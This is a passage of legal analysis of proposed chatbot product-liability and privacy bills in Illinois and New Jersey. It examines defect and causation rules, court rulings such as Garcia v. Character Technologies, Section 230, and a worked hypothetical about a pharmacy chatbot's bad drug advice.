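The bill made little progress. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), shows that it went to the House Judiciary – Civil Committee on 4 March and back to the Rules Committee on 27 March, under a rule for bills that miss a deadline. On 4 May, a Democratic working group on AI, which Gong-Gershowitz chairs, discussed it and three other bills at a "subject matter" hearing, where legislators do not vote. In June, the legislative tracker PolicyRisk's *Chatbot Provider-Liability* page still listed no votes, no cosponsors and no action after 27 March. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

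### Does the chatbot have to be defective?

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective. Someone who cuts a finger on an ordinary kitchen knife cannot recover from the maker, because a knife is supposed to be sharp, but they can if the cut happened because the handle snapped. Neither Section 7 nor HB 5044 mentions a defect.

Section 7 doesn't require a defect, although its wording seems to come from a rule that does. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which most states later adopted. Under Section 402A, a seller is liable even if it "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the user. Section 7 has the same two provisions in the same order. But Section 402A applies only to a product sold "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous"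 to the user, and Section 7 has no equivalent of those words.

Read literally, Section 7 makes a provider liable for every injury its chatbot causes. But a judge would have some reasons to require proof of a defect anyway. Courts generally expect a legislature to be explicit when it abandons a settled rule. The sentence declaring chatbots to be products would also have very little effect if users could already recover for any injury without proving a defect. In Illinois, the words "as other product liability actions" also suggest that a defect is required, since it is required in those actions. Gong-Gershowitz's explanation of the bill, in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, supports the same reading, since she said companies should meet "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product".

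But "any injury" is plain language, and judges usually start with the words of a statute. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed HB 5044, read it literally and called it "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". An Illinois court would probably still require a defect. The literal reading is stronger for the model bill, which does not refer to other product liability actions. Drafters could settle the question in either bill by adding a sentence on whether a defect is required.

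If a plaintiff does not need to prove a defect, the case depends almost entirely on what "caused" means. In an ordinary product case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the product had not been defective. Without a defect, the obvious comparison is with a world in which the person never used the chatbot, but that would make providers liable for far too much. Suppose a chatbot recommends a walk and the user trips on a kerb. The user would not have been there without the chatbot, but no sensible court would hold the provider liable. It would say that the recommendation was not the legal cause of the fall, because tripping on a kerb is not a risk that made the recommendation dangerous. To apply that test, however, the judge has to decide what was dangerous about the chatbot, which is close to deciding whether it was defective.

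Causation is even harder to prove in suicide cases, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which ends the responsibility of anyone who contributed to it. In *Turcios v. DeBruler* (2015), a man killed himself after his landlord began demolishing the building where his family still lived. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of his widow's wrongful death claim and said that suicide breaks the chain of causation in all but rare cases. HB 5044 does not change this rule. A bereaved family could argue that a chatbot encouraging suicide is one of those rare cases, because death is the very danger such a reply creates. The family would have to win that argument to be compensated, even though the bill seems to provide compensation for any injury.

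It is also unclear whose injuries count. Ordinary strict liability generally protects bystanders whom the maker could have foreseen, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Section 7 and HB 5044 cover injuries to "a user", which seems to exclude bystanders. But both texts define a user as "any natural person, regardless of age", presumably because Winters and colleagues wanted to include children. Read literally, that definition also covers people who have never used a chatbot, including someone shot by a person who planned the attack with one.

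### A sleeping tablet and a broken hip

Suppose Ruth, the user who could not sleep, lives in Illinois. She asks the chatbot on her pharmacy's website whether she can take an over-the-counter sleeping tablet with her prescription painkiller. A software firm built the chatbot, and the pharmacy added it to its site. The chatbot tells her a normal dose is fine. The two drugs together make her so drowsy that she falls on the stairs and breaks her hip, which costs her $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

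If Ruth sues for negligence, she has to prove that one of the companies was careless and that its carelessness caused her fall. Perhaps the software firm never tested the chatbot on combinations of drugs, or the pharmacy ignored complaints from other customers. Her lawyers would need the companies' internal records to find out. If both companies tested the chatbot properly and this was a rare error that reasonable tests would have missed, Ruth bears the whole cost. If a jury decided she was 20% to blame because she ignored the warning on the packet, her award would fall to $48,000. Under Illinois law, she would receive nothing if she was more than half to blame.

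Under ordinary strict product liability, Ruth would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective. She could argue that customers expect a pharmacy's chatbot not to approve a dangerous combination, or that the software firm could easily have made it refer such questions to a pharmacist. A single wrong answer might not be enough to show a defect. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether the usual design-defect analysis works for AI models.

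If Ruth won, the software firm would have to pay, but the pharmacy might not. In Illinois, a seller that did not make a product can usually leave the case once it has identified the manufacturer, unless it knew about the defect or helped to create it. If the pharmacy had written the chatbot's instructions about medicines, it would probably have to stay in the case. Ruth could also bring the pharmacy back into the case if the software firm could not pay. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this "innocent-seller" rule as one of several ways defendants have escaped product cases, and predicts that such escapes will become harder.

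Read literally, HB 5044 would require Ruth to prove only that the chatbot caused her injury. She would not need the software firm's test records or an expert's idea for a safer design. Both companies count as providers, so she could sue either or both. The pharmacy would probably invoke the innocent-seller rule, which the bill neither mentions nor repeals. Ruth would answer that the bill makes every provider liable, including one that only makes a chatbot available.

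If both companies were liable, their contract would probably determine how they shared the cost. A small pharmacy that had accepted the software firm's standard terms might have agreed to pay for everything. If the judge required a defect, HB 5044 would give Ruth much the same claim as ordinary product liability, except that she would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product.

### Garcia's claims about the app and about the words

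Even without a new statute, courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling is Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell. The company argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products and that they disagree about apps. A Florida court had found that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit alleging that the app distracted a driver and caused a crash. A California court had found Facebook more like a service.

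Some of Garcia's complaints were about what the characters had told Sewell about sex and suicide. Others were about the app itself, which did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, had characters that imitated human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the AI model behind the characters. According to Chambers, the ruling applies to chatbots the reasoning that courts had used in lawsuits over social media addiction.

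Ruth would have trouble with this distinction because her complaint is about a sentence. She would have to present it as a design problem, such as the lack of a referral to a pharmacist. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a reference book about mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them as technical tools, more like a compass. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines resembles both the book and the charts. Section 7 would make the comparison unnecessary, because it covers any injury from the use of a chatbot, including one caused by its words. That breadth is the clause's biggest advantage over *Garcia* for plaintiffs, but it also makes the clause more vulnerable to a free-speech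 challenge.

Character Technologies made such a challenge in *Garcia*, arguing that the First Amendment barred the suit because users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, but did not explain why words strung together by an AI model should count as expression. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reported that Conway had rejected the free-speech defence "at least for now".

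In July 2025 Conway denied a request that would have allowed an immediate appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. As a result, no appeals court will review her order, and other judges are free to disagree with it. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

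Companies continued to make both arguments in 2026. In May, Google argued that product liability does not suit the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots, in response to a father's suit over his son's suicide, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable when criminals use factual information. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The California suits now share the title *ChatGPT Product Liability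 Cases*, but the Superior Court order that coordinated them did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over false statements generated by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Even if a chatbot's output is speech, people can sue over damaging falsehoods. But the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not make publishers and broadcasters liable for defamation without some fault, such as carelessness. Section 7 makes providers liable even when they took all reasonable care. If courts come to treat chatbot output as speech, a provider could use *Gertz* to argue that liability without fault for a chatbot's words is unconstitutional. Declaring chatbots to be products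 would not defeat this argument, because a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by relabelling speech. A negligence claim would be less vulnerable to it because negligence requires fault.

### Section 230 and the missing third party

Companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out the three conditions for this protection in a case about Instagram. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else must have provided that information. The court held that claims about Instagram's design features fell outside this protection.

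The third condition is particularly hard for chatbot companies to meet. If a Facebook user posts a dangerous diet, Facebook can claim protection because the user wrote it. If ChatGPT writes the diet, there may be no other author. Reason sets out the argument that the chatbot is the speaker. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) said that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, although no court had settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle it in 2023 with a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting.

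The first rulings give plaintiffs some encouragement. In March 2026 the court in *Bouck v. Meta* rejected a Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Suddeth*, also decided that March, Meta kept its Section 230 protection because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithm amplified content. In a July article, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson nevertheless found courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at an early stage.

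Baran, Kim and Halberstadter disagree with *Bouck*. They argue that a company offering a generative tool should keep its protection because the tool responds to the user's input and works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This argument is reasonable for a tool used by advertisers, who ask for particular text and then choose to publish it. It is weaker for a chatbot that answers Ruth, who only asked a question. A provider would have a better case if its chatbot had copied the bad advice from someone else's website.

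Illinois cannot remove the defence, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The defence may also help a shop more than it helps the company that built the chatbot. Ruth's pharmacy could argue that the information came from someone else, because the software firm's chatbot wrote the answer. Ruth would reply that the pharmacy chose the chatbot, gave it instructions and presented it as its own. If the pharmacy won this argument, Ruth could sue only the software firm, however broadly HB 5044 defines a provider.

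A defendant whose Section 230 defense fails can still contest duty, injury and causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. HB 5044 would remove most of the argument about duty but leave the arguments about injury and causation.

### NetChoice's case against strict liability

In her 1 May testimony on Illinois HB 5044, Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, concentrated on whether strict liability suits AI. She did not mention free speech or Section 230, although a week earlier NetChoice (2026) had called a Minnesota chatbot bill a "constitutionally suspect speech regulation".

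According to Bos, strict liability works for a brake pad because the pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways. A chatbot changes through updates and retraining, and the same output can help one user and harm another. No developer can foresee every failure before release, so liability would be unlimited and impossible to plan for. Bos also argued that fraud and negligence law already compensates people harmed by dishonest or careless companies.

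Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, had used medical products as her guide in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) to argue that product liability can handle systems that learn and change. Bos herself included pharmaceuticals in her list of predictable products, although a drug that helps one patient can harm another. Courts deal with this partly through warnings, and generally do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a prescription drug's unavoidable side effects if it warned about them properly. So product liability can cover a product whose effects vary from person to person. But the example also counts against reading Section 7 literally, because the section makes no allowance for unavoidable risks.

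Chatbot updates don't help Bos's argument much either. The provider decides when to make them and can correct a dangerous fault for every user at once, while a brake manufacturer has to find the affected cars.

Supporters of HB 5044 emphasised accountability. Kara Williams of EPIC told legislators it would bring "justice for people who have suffered severe harm". Gong-Gershowitz said it would close a loophole. Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, said her office supported the bill after reviewing cases of harm from chatbots' false information, according to The Center Square. These are good reasons to hold careless companies liable, but they do not explain why careful companies should be liable too.

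An older argument for that comes from *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that manufacturers are better able than the public to anticipate hazards and guard against them. They can also insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost among their customers, while a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. This argument applies well to a company like OpenAI, which can spread the cost of a rare wrong answer over an enormous number of users, but less well to a start-up with a few hundred customers.

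At the hearing on 4 May, Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network also objected that different standards in each state could hurt start-ups and favour large technology companies. Representative Daniel Didech answered that even the smallest carmaker has to fit seat belts. Kahn replied that he accepted core safety rules, but that broad strict liability could hurt small companies disproportionately. The seat belt comparison does not answer that concern, because a carmaker that fits seat belts has done what the rule requires. Read literally, HB 5044 would make a small company liable if its chatbot injured someone, whatever precautions it had taken.

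NetChoice's confidence in existing law also has limits. It is content for courts to apply fraud and negligence law to chatbots, but on 27 May it opposed a different Illinois chatbot bill, SB 316, partly because one clause preserved the product liability claims that people can already bring.

Bos has a stronger argument when she complains that HB 5044 does not explain what it means to cause an injury. She asked whether a provider would be liable if a user misused the chatbot or ignored its warnings. Section 6 of the model bill partly answers this by preserving existing defences, so a provider could still blame the user's misuse, but HB 5044 omits that section. Bos also warned that the definition of a chatbot could cover search results, GPS directions and the description of a Spotify playlist. The playlist is a poor example because its description does not simulate a conversation, but a search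 engine that answers follow-up questions does.

HB 5044 does not define harm either, as The Center Square pointed out. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong tax advice and the user has to pay a $3,000 penalty. Since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), Illinois courts have generally refused to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases. It is unclear whether the phrase "any injury" would change that. Another Illinois bill, Senator Sue Rezin's SB 3368, the *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), would explicitly bar companies from disclaiming liability for misleading or harmful answers that lead to financial loss or bodily harm, including harm to third parties. HB 5044 does not specify whether a provider could avoid liability through its terms of service.

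## What New Jersey's A5607 takes from the model bill

New Jersey's A5607 contains most sections of the People-First Chatbot Bill, often in the same words, including the one section that appears in Illinois HB 5044. A5607 lets a provider keep conversations for up to two years, a shorter period than the model bill allows, and sets a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation.

New Jersey bills come with an official statement that summarises them, and *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reprints the one for A5607 in full. The statement is not part of the law. Some of its items, such as a ban on "processing a user's chat log or personal data under certain circumstances", are too brief to show what a clause requires. Giella supplies some of the missing detail. The last column of the table follows the statement, except where it cites Giella.

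| Subject | January text | June text | A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data from outside the chat | Only for an express request, with affirmative consent | Same | Same |
| Advertising | No use of chat logs to choose or tailor advertisements | Same | Restricts use of chat logs; no detail given |
| Children's data | Parent's consent below 13 or 18; no training on minors' messages | Same | Restricted, according to Giella; no age given |
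| Training on adults' messages | Only with affirmative consent | Same | Restricted, according to Giella |
| Profiling | Personality and behaviour | Emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities | Personality and behaviour |
| Sale of chat logs | Banned | Same | Banned |
| Keeping chat logs | Up to 10 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years |
| What users can obtain | Chat logs | Chat logs and personal data | Chat logs |
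| Retaliation against users | Banned | Same | Banned |
| Security program | Required; provider must publish it | Same | Required; publication not in the statement |
| Posing as a professional | Banned | Same | Banned, according to Giella |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start, hourly and when asked | Same | Not in the statement |
| Wiretap warrant for chat logs | Required | Same | Not in the statement |
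| Risk assessment | Monthly, for risks of harm to users | No set interval; covered harms, emotional dependence, compulsive usage | Monthly, for risks of harm to users |
| Reducing risks | For all users, as the rules require | Provider must disable risky features for minors | As the Attorney General's rules require |
| Publication | Monthly, about the chatbot | At least quarterly, about the assessment | About the chatbot; no interval given |
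| Injuries | Chatbot is a product; provider liable despite all reasonable care | Same | Same; the words on reasonable care come from Giella |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general, district attorney or municipality; no amount for penalties | Same | Attorney General; $5,000 per violation |
| Users' damages | Actual loss or $5,000 per data violation; actual loss or $5,000 in total for disclosure violations | Same | Actual loss or $5,000 per violation of "certain provisions" |
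| Punitive damages | For reckless and knowing violations | Same | Not in the statement |

### An October bill with January wording

The statement lists seven prohibitions, in the same order as the seven in Section 2 of the model bill. The first, on outside data, repeats the original almost word for word. Giella reports that A5607 covers customer-service and productivity chatbots as well as general-purpose ones, and applies to businesses that merely make a chatbot available, so the sponsors seem to have kept the model's broad definitions.

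A5607 also fills in the brackets left open in the model bill. It assigns the job of writing the detailed rules to the Attorney General. Neither the statement nor Giella gives the age A5607 sets for parental consent.

Miller, Sweeney and Danielsen introduced A5607 about four months after the June text appeared, but they clearly worked from the January text. The statement describes profiling as classifying a user's "personality or behavioral characteristics", a phrase that Winters and colleagues had removed by June. It also includes the monthly assessment, the general duty to mitigate risks, and a right for users to access their chat logs but not other personal data. It uses none of the terms introduced in June, such as "covered harm" and "compulsive usage". Neither the statement nor EPIC's announcement explains why the sponsors used the earlier text. They may have started drafting before June.

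The older wording is mostly an advantage for adults. It keeps the general duty to mitigate risks, so the Attorney General could, for example, require providers to interrupt a conversation in which an adult describes a plan for suicide. It also keeps the broader limits on profiling.

Minors would lose the June rule that requires providers to disable features that put them at unreasonable risk. The Attorney General could write a similar rule under the general duty to mitigate, but would not have to. The two approaches do not conflict, so legislators could add the June rule for minors and keep the January duty to everyone else.

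### Two years of conversations

The two-year limit would restrict how long a provider could collect details of someone's life from what they typed, but conversations could be deleted before New Jersey's deadline for a lawsuit. An injured person generally has two years to sue, and an injured child usually has until the age of 20. If a man attempted suicide after talking to a chatbot every day for 18 months and sued on the last possible day, every conversation from before the attempt would be more than two years old, and the provider should have deleted it. A child whom a chatbot harmed at 12 could sue eight years later, about six years after the conversations should have been deleted. These examples assume that the two years run separately from each message, which the statement does not specify.

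The bill has an exception for chats that another law requires a provider to keep. Courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, so a prompt letter from a lawyer should stop the provider from deleting the chats. This would not help a family that goes two years without looking at a dead relative's account. Losing the chats would matter less if a plaintiff could prove the case from the chatbot's general design, but the suits against OpenAI depend heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to particular people.

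The drafters could fix the problem and keep the short limit, for instance by letting users choose to keep their chats longer, or by requiring a provider to preserve a minor's chats in a separate archive that it could not use for anything else. An archive would retain some of the privacy risk that the limit removes.

### The price of a violation

The People-First Chatbot Bill lets public officials seek civil penalties but does not set an amount. A5607 sets the penalty at $5,000 for each violation. According to A5607's statement, the penalty applies to violations of "the bill's provisions" generally, so it covers the risk assessments, which users cannot sue over under the model bill. A provider that skipped its monthly assessment for a year could owe $60,000. That sum would matter little to OpenAI but might force a student to shut down a homemade chatbot.

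Other New Jersey technology laws allow larger penalties. The state's Data Privacy Act, for example, allows up to $10,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one, according to the law firm Orrick. But the statement describes the $5,000 penalty in A5607 as a fixed amount, not a maximum. A judge who thought it too harsh for a minor lapse could not choose a smaller sum, but might count several lapses as one violation.

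The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a provider to stop. The model bill goes further and lets officials recover damages or restitution for residents, who might then get some money without hiring a lawyer. The statement does not mention this power. Penalties normally go to the state, so a user whose chats a company had sold might have to sue to receive anything.

### What the statement leaves out

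Neither the statement nor Giella mentions the notice that a chatbot is not human, the warrant rule, punitive damages or suits by municipalities. The sponsors may have dropped all four, but the statement's silence is weak evidence of that, because it also omits the ban on posing as a professional and the rule that a provider is liable even if it took all reasonable care, both of which Giella reports are in A5607.

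The notice is the most likely of the four to be missing, because other New Jersey bills already deal with it. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732* (2026) would require operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Sweeney, a sponsor of A5607, introduced it in March with two colleagues. BillTrack50's *NJ A4730* (2026) describes another March bill, which would require a notice for chatbots in trade or commerce only if a reasonable person would take the software for a human.

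New Jersey also has a Bot Act, in force since July 2020. According to Orrick's summary, it requires anyone who uses an automated account to sell or advertise something, or to win support in an election, to disclose the bot at the start. None of these measures clearly gives Ruth what the model bill would. She knows that ChatGPT is software, it is not selling her anything when she asks about sleep, and she might have trouble showing that a general-purpose chatbot is a "companion". If A5607 lacks the notice, she would probably have no right to an hourly reminder even if both March bills passed.

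Without the model bill's warrant rule, existing New Jersey law would govern how police could obtain a user's chats. In *Facebook v. State* (2023), investigators wanted copies of users' new messages every 15 minutes for up to 30 days. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that they needed a wiretap order because this was so close to listening to a live conversation. An ordinary warrant is generally enough for messages that a company has already stored. The model bill would require a wiretap warrant for stored chats too, so omitting that rule would make them easier for police to obtain.

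New Jersey's Punitive Damages Act would allow punitive damages in some cases anyway, when a defendant acted with malice or with wanton disregard for people's safety. It generally caps them at $350,000 or five times the compensation, whichever is greater. A family whose child had died could use that law in a product liability case. It would be harder to use against a company that misused someone's chats without causing a loss, because the plaintiff must first win compensation for actual harm.

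The clause on local enforcement would have needed changes in any case, because New Jersey has no district attorneys and its county prosecutors deal mainly with crime. If the bill also omits municipalities, cities such as Newark and Camden could not sue a chatbot provider under it, and public enforcement would depend on one state office.

### What Ruth could recover

According to the statement, a user who wins a claim under A5607 would receive actual damages or $5,000 for each violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable attorney fees and court costs. Giella mentions actual damages, fees and costs, but not the $5,000 alternative.

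The statement is the better source because it accompanies the bill and sets out the remedy in full, while Giella summarises the remedy in half a sentence. The statement also matches the model bill's rule on data violations. Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* also supports it, citing a critic's warning about the bill's "statutory-damages structure", which implies that users are not limited to recovering their actual losses.

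Suppose Ruth lives in New Jersey. Her chatbot provider uses her messages about insomnia to choose 10 advertisements, and she spends $200 on a supplement from one of them. The provider also sells her chat log to a data broker. On four occasions, its chatbot describes its advice to her as a doctor's opinion. If a court counts each of these as a separate violation, the awards would be:

| What the provider did | Model bill | A5607 |
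|---|---|---|
| Chose 10 advertisements from her chats | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Sold her chat log once | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Presented its advice as a doctor's four times | $5,000 | $20,000 or nothing |
| Total, before legal fees | $60,000 | $75,000 or $55,000 |

The statement does not mention the model bill's cap on awards for disclosure violations, so Ruth might receive $5,000 for each of the four claims to be a doctor. But it says users can sue only over "certain provisions", which it does not list. If the ban on posing as a professional is not among them, she would receive nothing for those claims. If Giella's account were complete, Ruth's whole award would be $200 plus her legal costs.

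Small changes in the facts or the wording would change these figures substantially. If the court treated the 10 advertisements as a single violation, Ruth would receive $45,000 less under either bill. If the provider had also kept her chats for three years, she would receive another $5,000 under A5607 but nothing more under the model bill.

The statement's wording is ambiguous about how much Ruth could recover for a larger loss. If the broker passed the log to her employer, and she lost her job and $90,000 in wages, a court might compare that loss with the $75,000 total and award her $90,000. It might instead make the comparison for each violation and award her $90,000 for the sale and $5,000 for each of the other 14 violations, or $160,000 altogether. The model bill has much the same ambiguity for data violations.

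Ruth would also have to show that the violations harmed her. Section 8 of the model bill declares that any breach of the data or disclosure rules is an injury. The statement for A5607 has no such declaration and refers to a user "who has been harmed". The New Jersey Supreme Court considered a similar requirement in *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), in which furniture buyers complained that their contracts contained unlawful refund terms. The court held that the buyers, whose furniture had arrived on time and in good condition, could not recover a statutory penalty because the terms had not harmed them, but it added that harm need not be financial.

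A court that followed *Spade* would probably accept that the advertisement that led Ruth to buy the supplement harmed her. The provider would argue that the other nine, which she ignored, did not. If the provider won on that point, the award for advertisements would fall from $50,000 to $5,000. Ruth might answer that the harm was the use of her private messages, whether or not she bought anything. The sponsors could avoid this dispute by adding the model bill's sentence, which would be more useful in state court than in federal court.

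The provider would separately owe the civil penalty, which would be $75,000 if all 15 violations counted. That would bring the cost of mistreating Ruth to $150,000 before legal fees. The same conduct towards 1,000 users could cost $150 million, though much of that would depend on how judges counted violations and whether users could prove harm.

### Not reasonably fit, suitable or safe

If a chatbot injured Ruth, her claim would have to meet the requirements of the New Jersey Products Liability Act of 1987. The Act makes a manufacturer or seller liable only if the injured person proves that the product was "not reasonably fit, suitable or safe" for its intended purpose because it departed from the manufacturer's specifications or performance standards, lacked an adequate warning, or had a defective design. The Act does not define "product", so without A5607 a New Jersey judge would have to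 decide whether a chatbot is one, as Judge Conway did in Florida.

A5607 would settle that question. According to the statement, a chatbot would be a product for the purposes of "a product liability action". The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* also says the bill would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. The Products Liability Act uses the same term for almost any claim over harm caused by a product, whatever the legal theory. The main exception is a claim that the seller broke an express warranty.

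That definition makes it harder to read the bill's duty literally, as covering injuries from a chatbot that has no defect. If a chatbot is a product, a claim that it injured someone seems to be a product liability action, for which the Products Liability Act requires proof of a defect. Illinois courts would have to find that requirement mainly in earlier cases, but New Jersey has it in a statute, and courts try to read two statutes so that both have effect. Pizarro quotes Danielsen telling the committee that the bill makes a chatbot "a product under the liability framework", which sounds more like extending the existing rules than replacing them.

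A plaintiff could reply that A5607 is newer and deals specifically with chatbots, so it should prevail where it conflicts with the 1987 Act. The words "all reasonable care" might also help the plaintiff. New Jersey product liability law retains some ideas from negligence, since it defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have given. A court could read "all reasonable care" as removing those ideas for chatbots, while still requiring the plaintiff to prove that something was wrong with the product. This compromise is plausible, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by stating how the bill relates to the 1987 Act.

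If chatbots count as products, injured users might also lose the ordinary negligence claim against a provider. New Jersey courts generally do not allow a separate negligence claim over a harmful product, because the Products Liability Act replaces it. In California, the Raines can sue OpenAI for both strict liability and negligence. The New Jersey Supreme Court also rejected a consumer fraud claim that was really about the safety of a drug in *Sinclair v. Merck* (2008), but held in *Sun Chemical v. Fike* (2020) that a buyer could bring a fraud claim over a seller's false statements alongside a product claim. A chatbot provider that lied about its safety tests could therefore still face a fraud claim.

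Section 6 of the model bill states that the bill does not affect other rights and claims. If A5607 contains that section, a user could argue that the right to sue for negligence survives. The provider would answer that the 1987 Act, not the new law, had taken that right away. Most plaintiffs would probably be better off even without a negligence claim, since they would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product. Losing the claim could hurt someone with strong evidence of carelessness but no convincing proof of a defect.

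If Ruth sued in New Jersey over her broken hip, she could again argue that the pharmacy's chatbot should have referred her question to a pharmacist. The software firm would have a defence if no practical and feasible alternative design existed when the product left its control. This rule suits a product like a ladder, which leaves the factory once. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot can be safe at launch and become harmful after it takes in new data. A chatbot that runs on the firm's own computers arguably never leaves the firm's control, so Ruth could ask the court to consider what the firm could have done on the day she asked her question.

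Ruth could also complain about the warning. Many chatbots display a general warning that their answers can contain mistakes, and the firm would rely on it. Ruth would argue that this does not warn anyone about a dangerous mixture of drugs, particularly when the chatbot has just told them a normal dose is fine.

Ruth's most promising argument might be that the chatbot failed to meet the firm's own performance standards. If the firm's internal rules required it to refuse questions about combining drugs, and it answered one, Ruth could compare the chatbot to a ladder with one badly welded rung, and she would not have to propose a better design. The argument is untested, and the firm would say that every chatbot it makes is known to give an occasional wrong answer. The argument would also give companies a reason to keep their written standards vague.

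Ruth's conduct would matter less in New Jersey than in Illinois. Carelessly failing to read the packet would not normally reduce her award, because New Jersey courts consider a user's fault in product cases mainly when the user knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead. If she had read the warning and taken both drugs anyway, a jury could reduce her $60,000 or award her nothing. The pharmacy could usually leave the case by identifying the software firm in a sworn statement, unless the pharmacy had significant control over the chatbot's design or knew about the defect. Like its counterpart in Illinois, that rule conflicts with the bill, which makes everyone who offers a chatbot a provider.

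The Products Liability Act covers physical injury, death, emotional harm and damage to other property. It does not cover financial loss alone, so a user who paid a tax penalty after bad advice would need another kind of claim. Claims for emotional harm without physical injury are also difficult. In *Sinclair*, people who had taken the painkiller Vioxx wanted the manufacturer to pay for medical monitoring, and the court rejected their claim because they had no present physical injury. A chatbot provider would probably cite that case against a user who had become emotionally dependent but not physically ill.

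The 1987 Products Liability Act might help people whom the bill's duty leaves out. According to the statement, a provider must ensure that its chatbot does not injure "a user". The Illinois bill has the same limit, but the model bill states the duty without it. The Act lets any injured person bring a claim, so a bystander shot by someone who had planned the attack with a chatbot could rely on the declaration that chatbots are products, even if the new duty did not apply. The bystander would still have to prove a defect and persuade the court that the provider, and not only the gunman, had caused the injury.

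### The privacy law already in force

New Jersey has also had a general Data Privacy Act in effect since 15 January 2025. The act began as the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S332* (2022), which still has the title of a bill about notifying consumers, although legislators amended it repeatedly before its approval in January 2024. The act lets people see, correct and delete the personal data a company holds about them, and opt out of the sale of their data, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling.

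Large chatbot providers already have to follow these rules under New Jersey's Data Privacy Act, which applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 New Jersey consumers in a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling it. A5607 apparently has no such threshold, so it would also apply to small start-ups that the Act does not cover.

The two laws would overlap least on advertising. The Data Privacy Act defines targeted advertising as advertising based on what someone does across unrelated websites and apps, and it excludes ads based on activity within a company's own services. So a provider that used Ruth's conversation with its own chatbot to choose an ad would probably not need to offer her an opt-out. If A5607 follows the model bill here, the provider could not use the conversation to choose ads.

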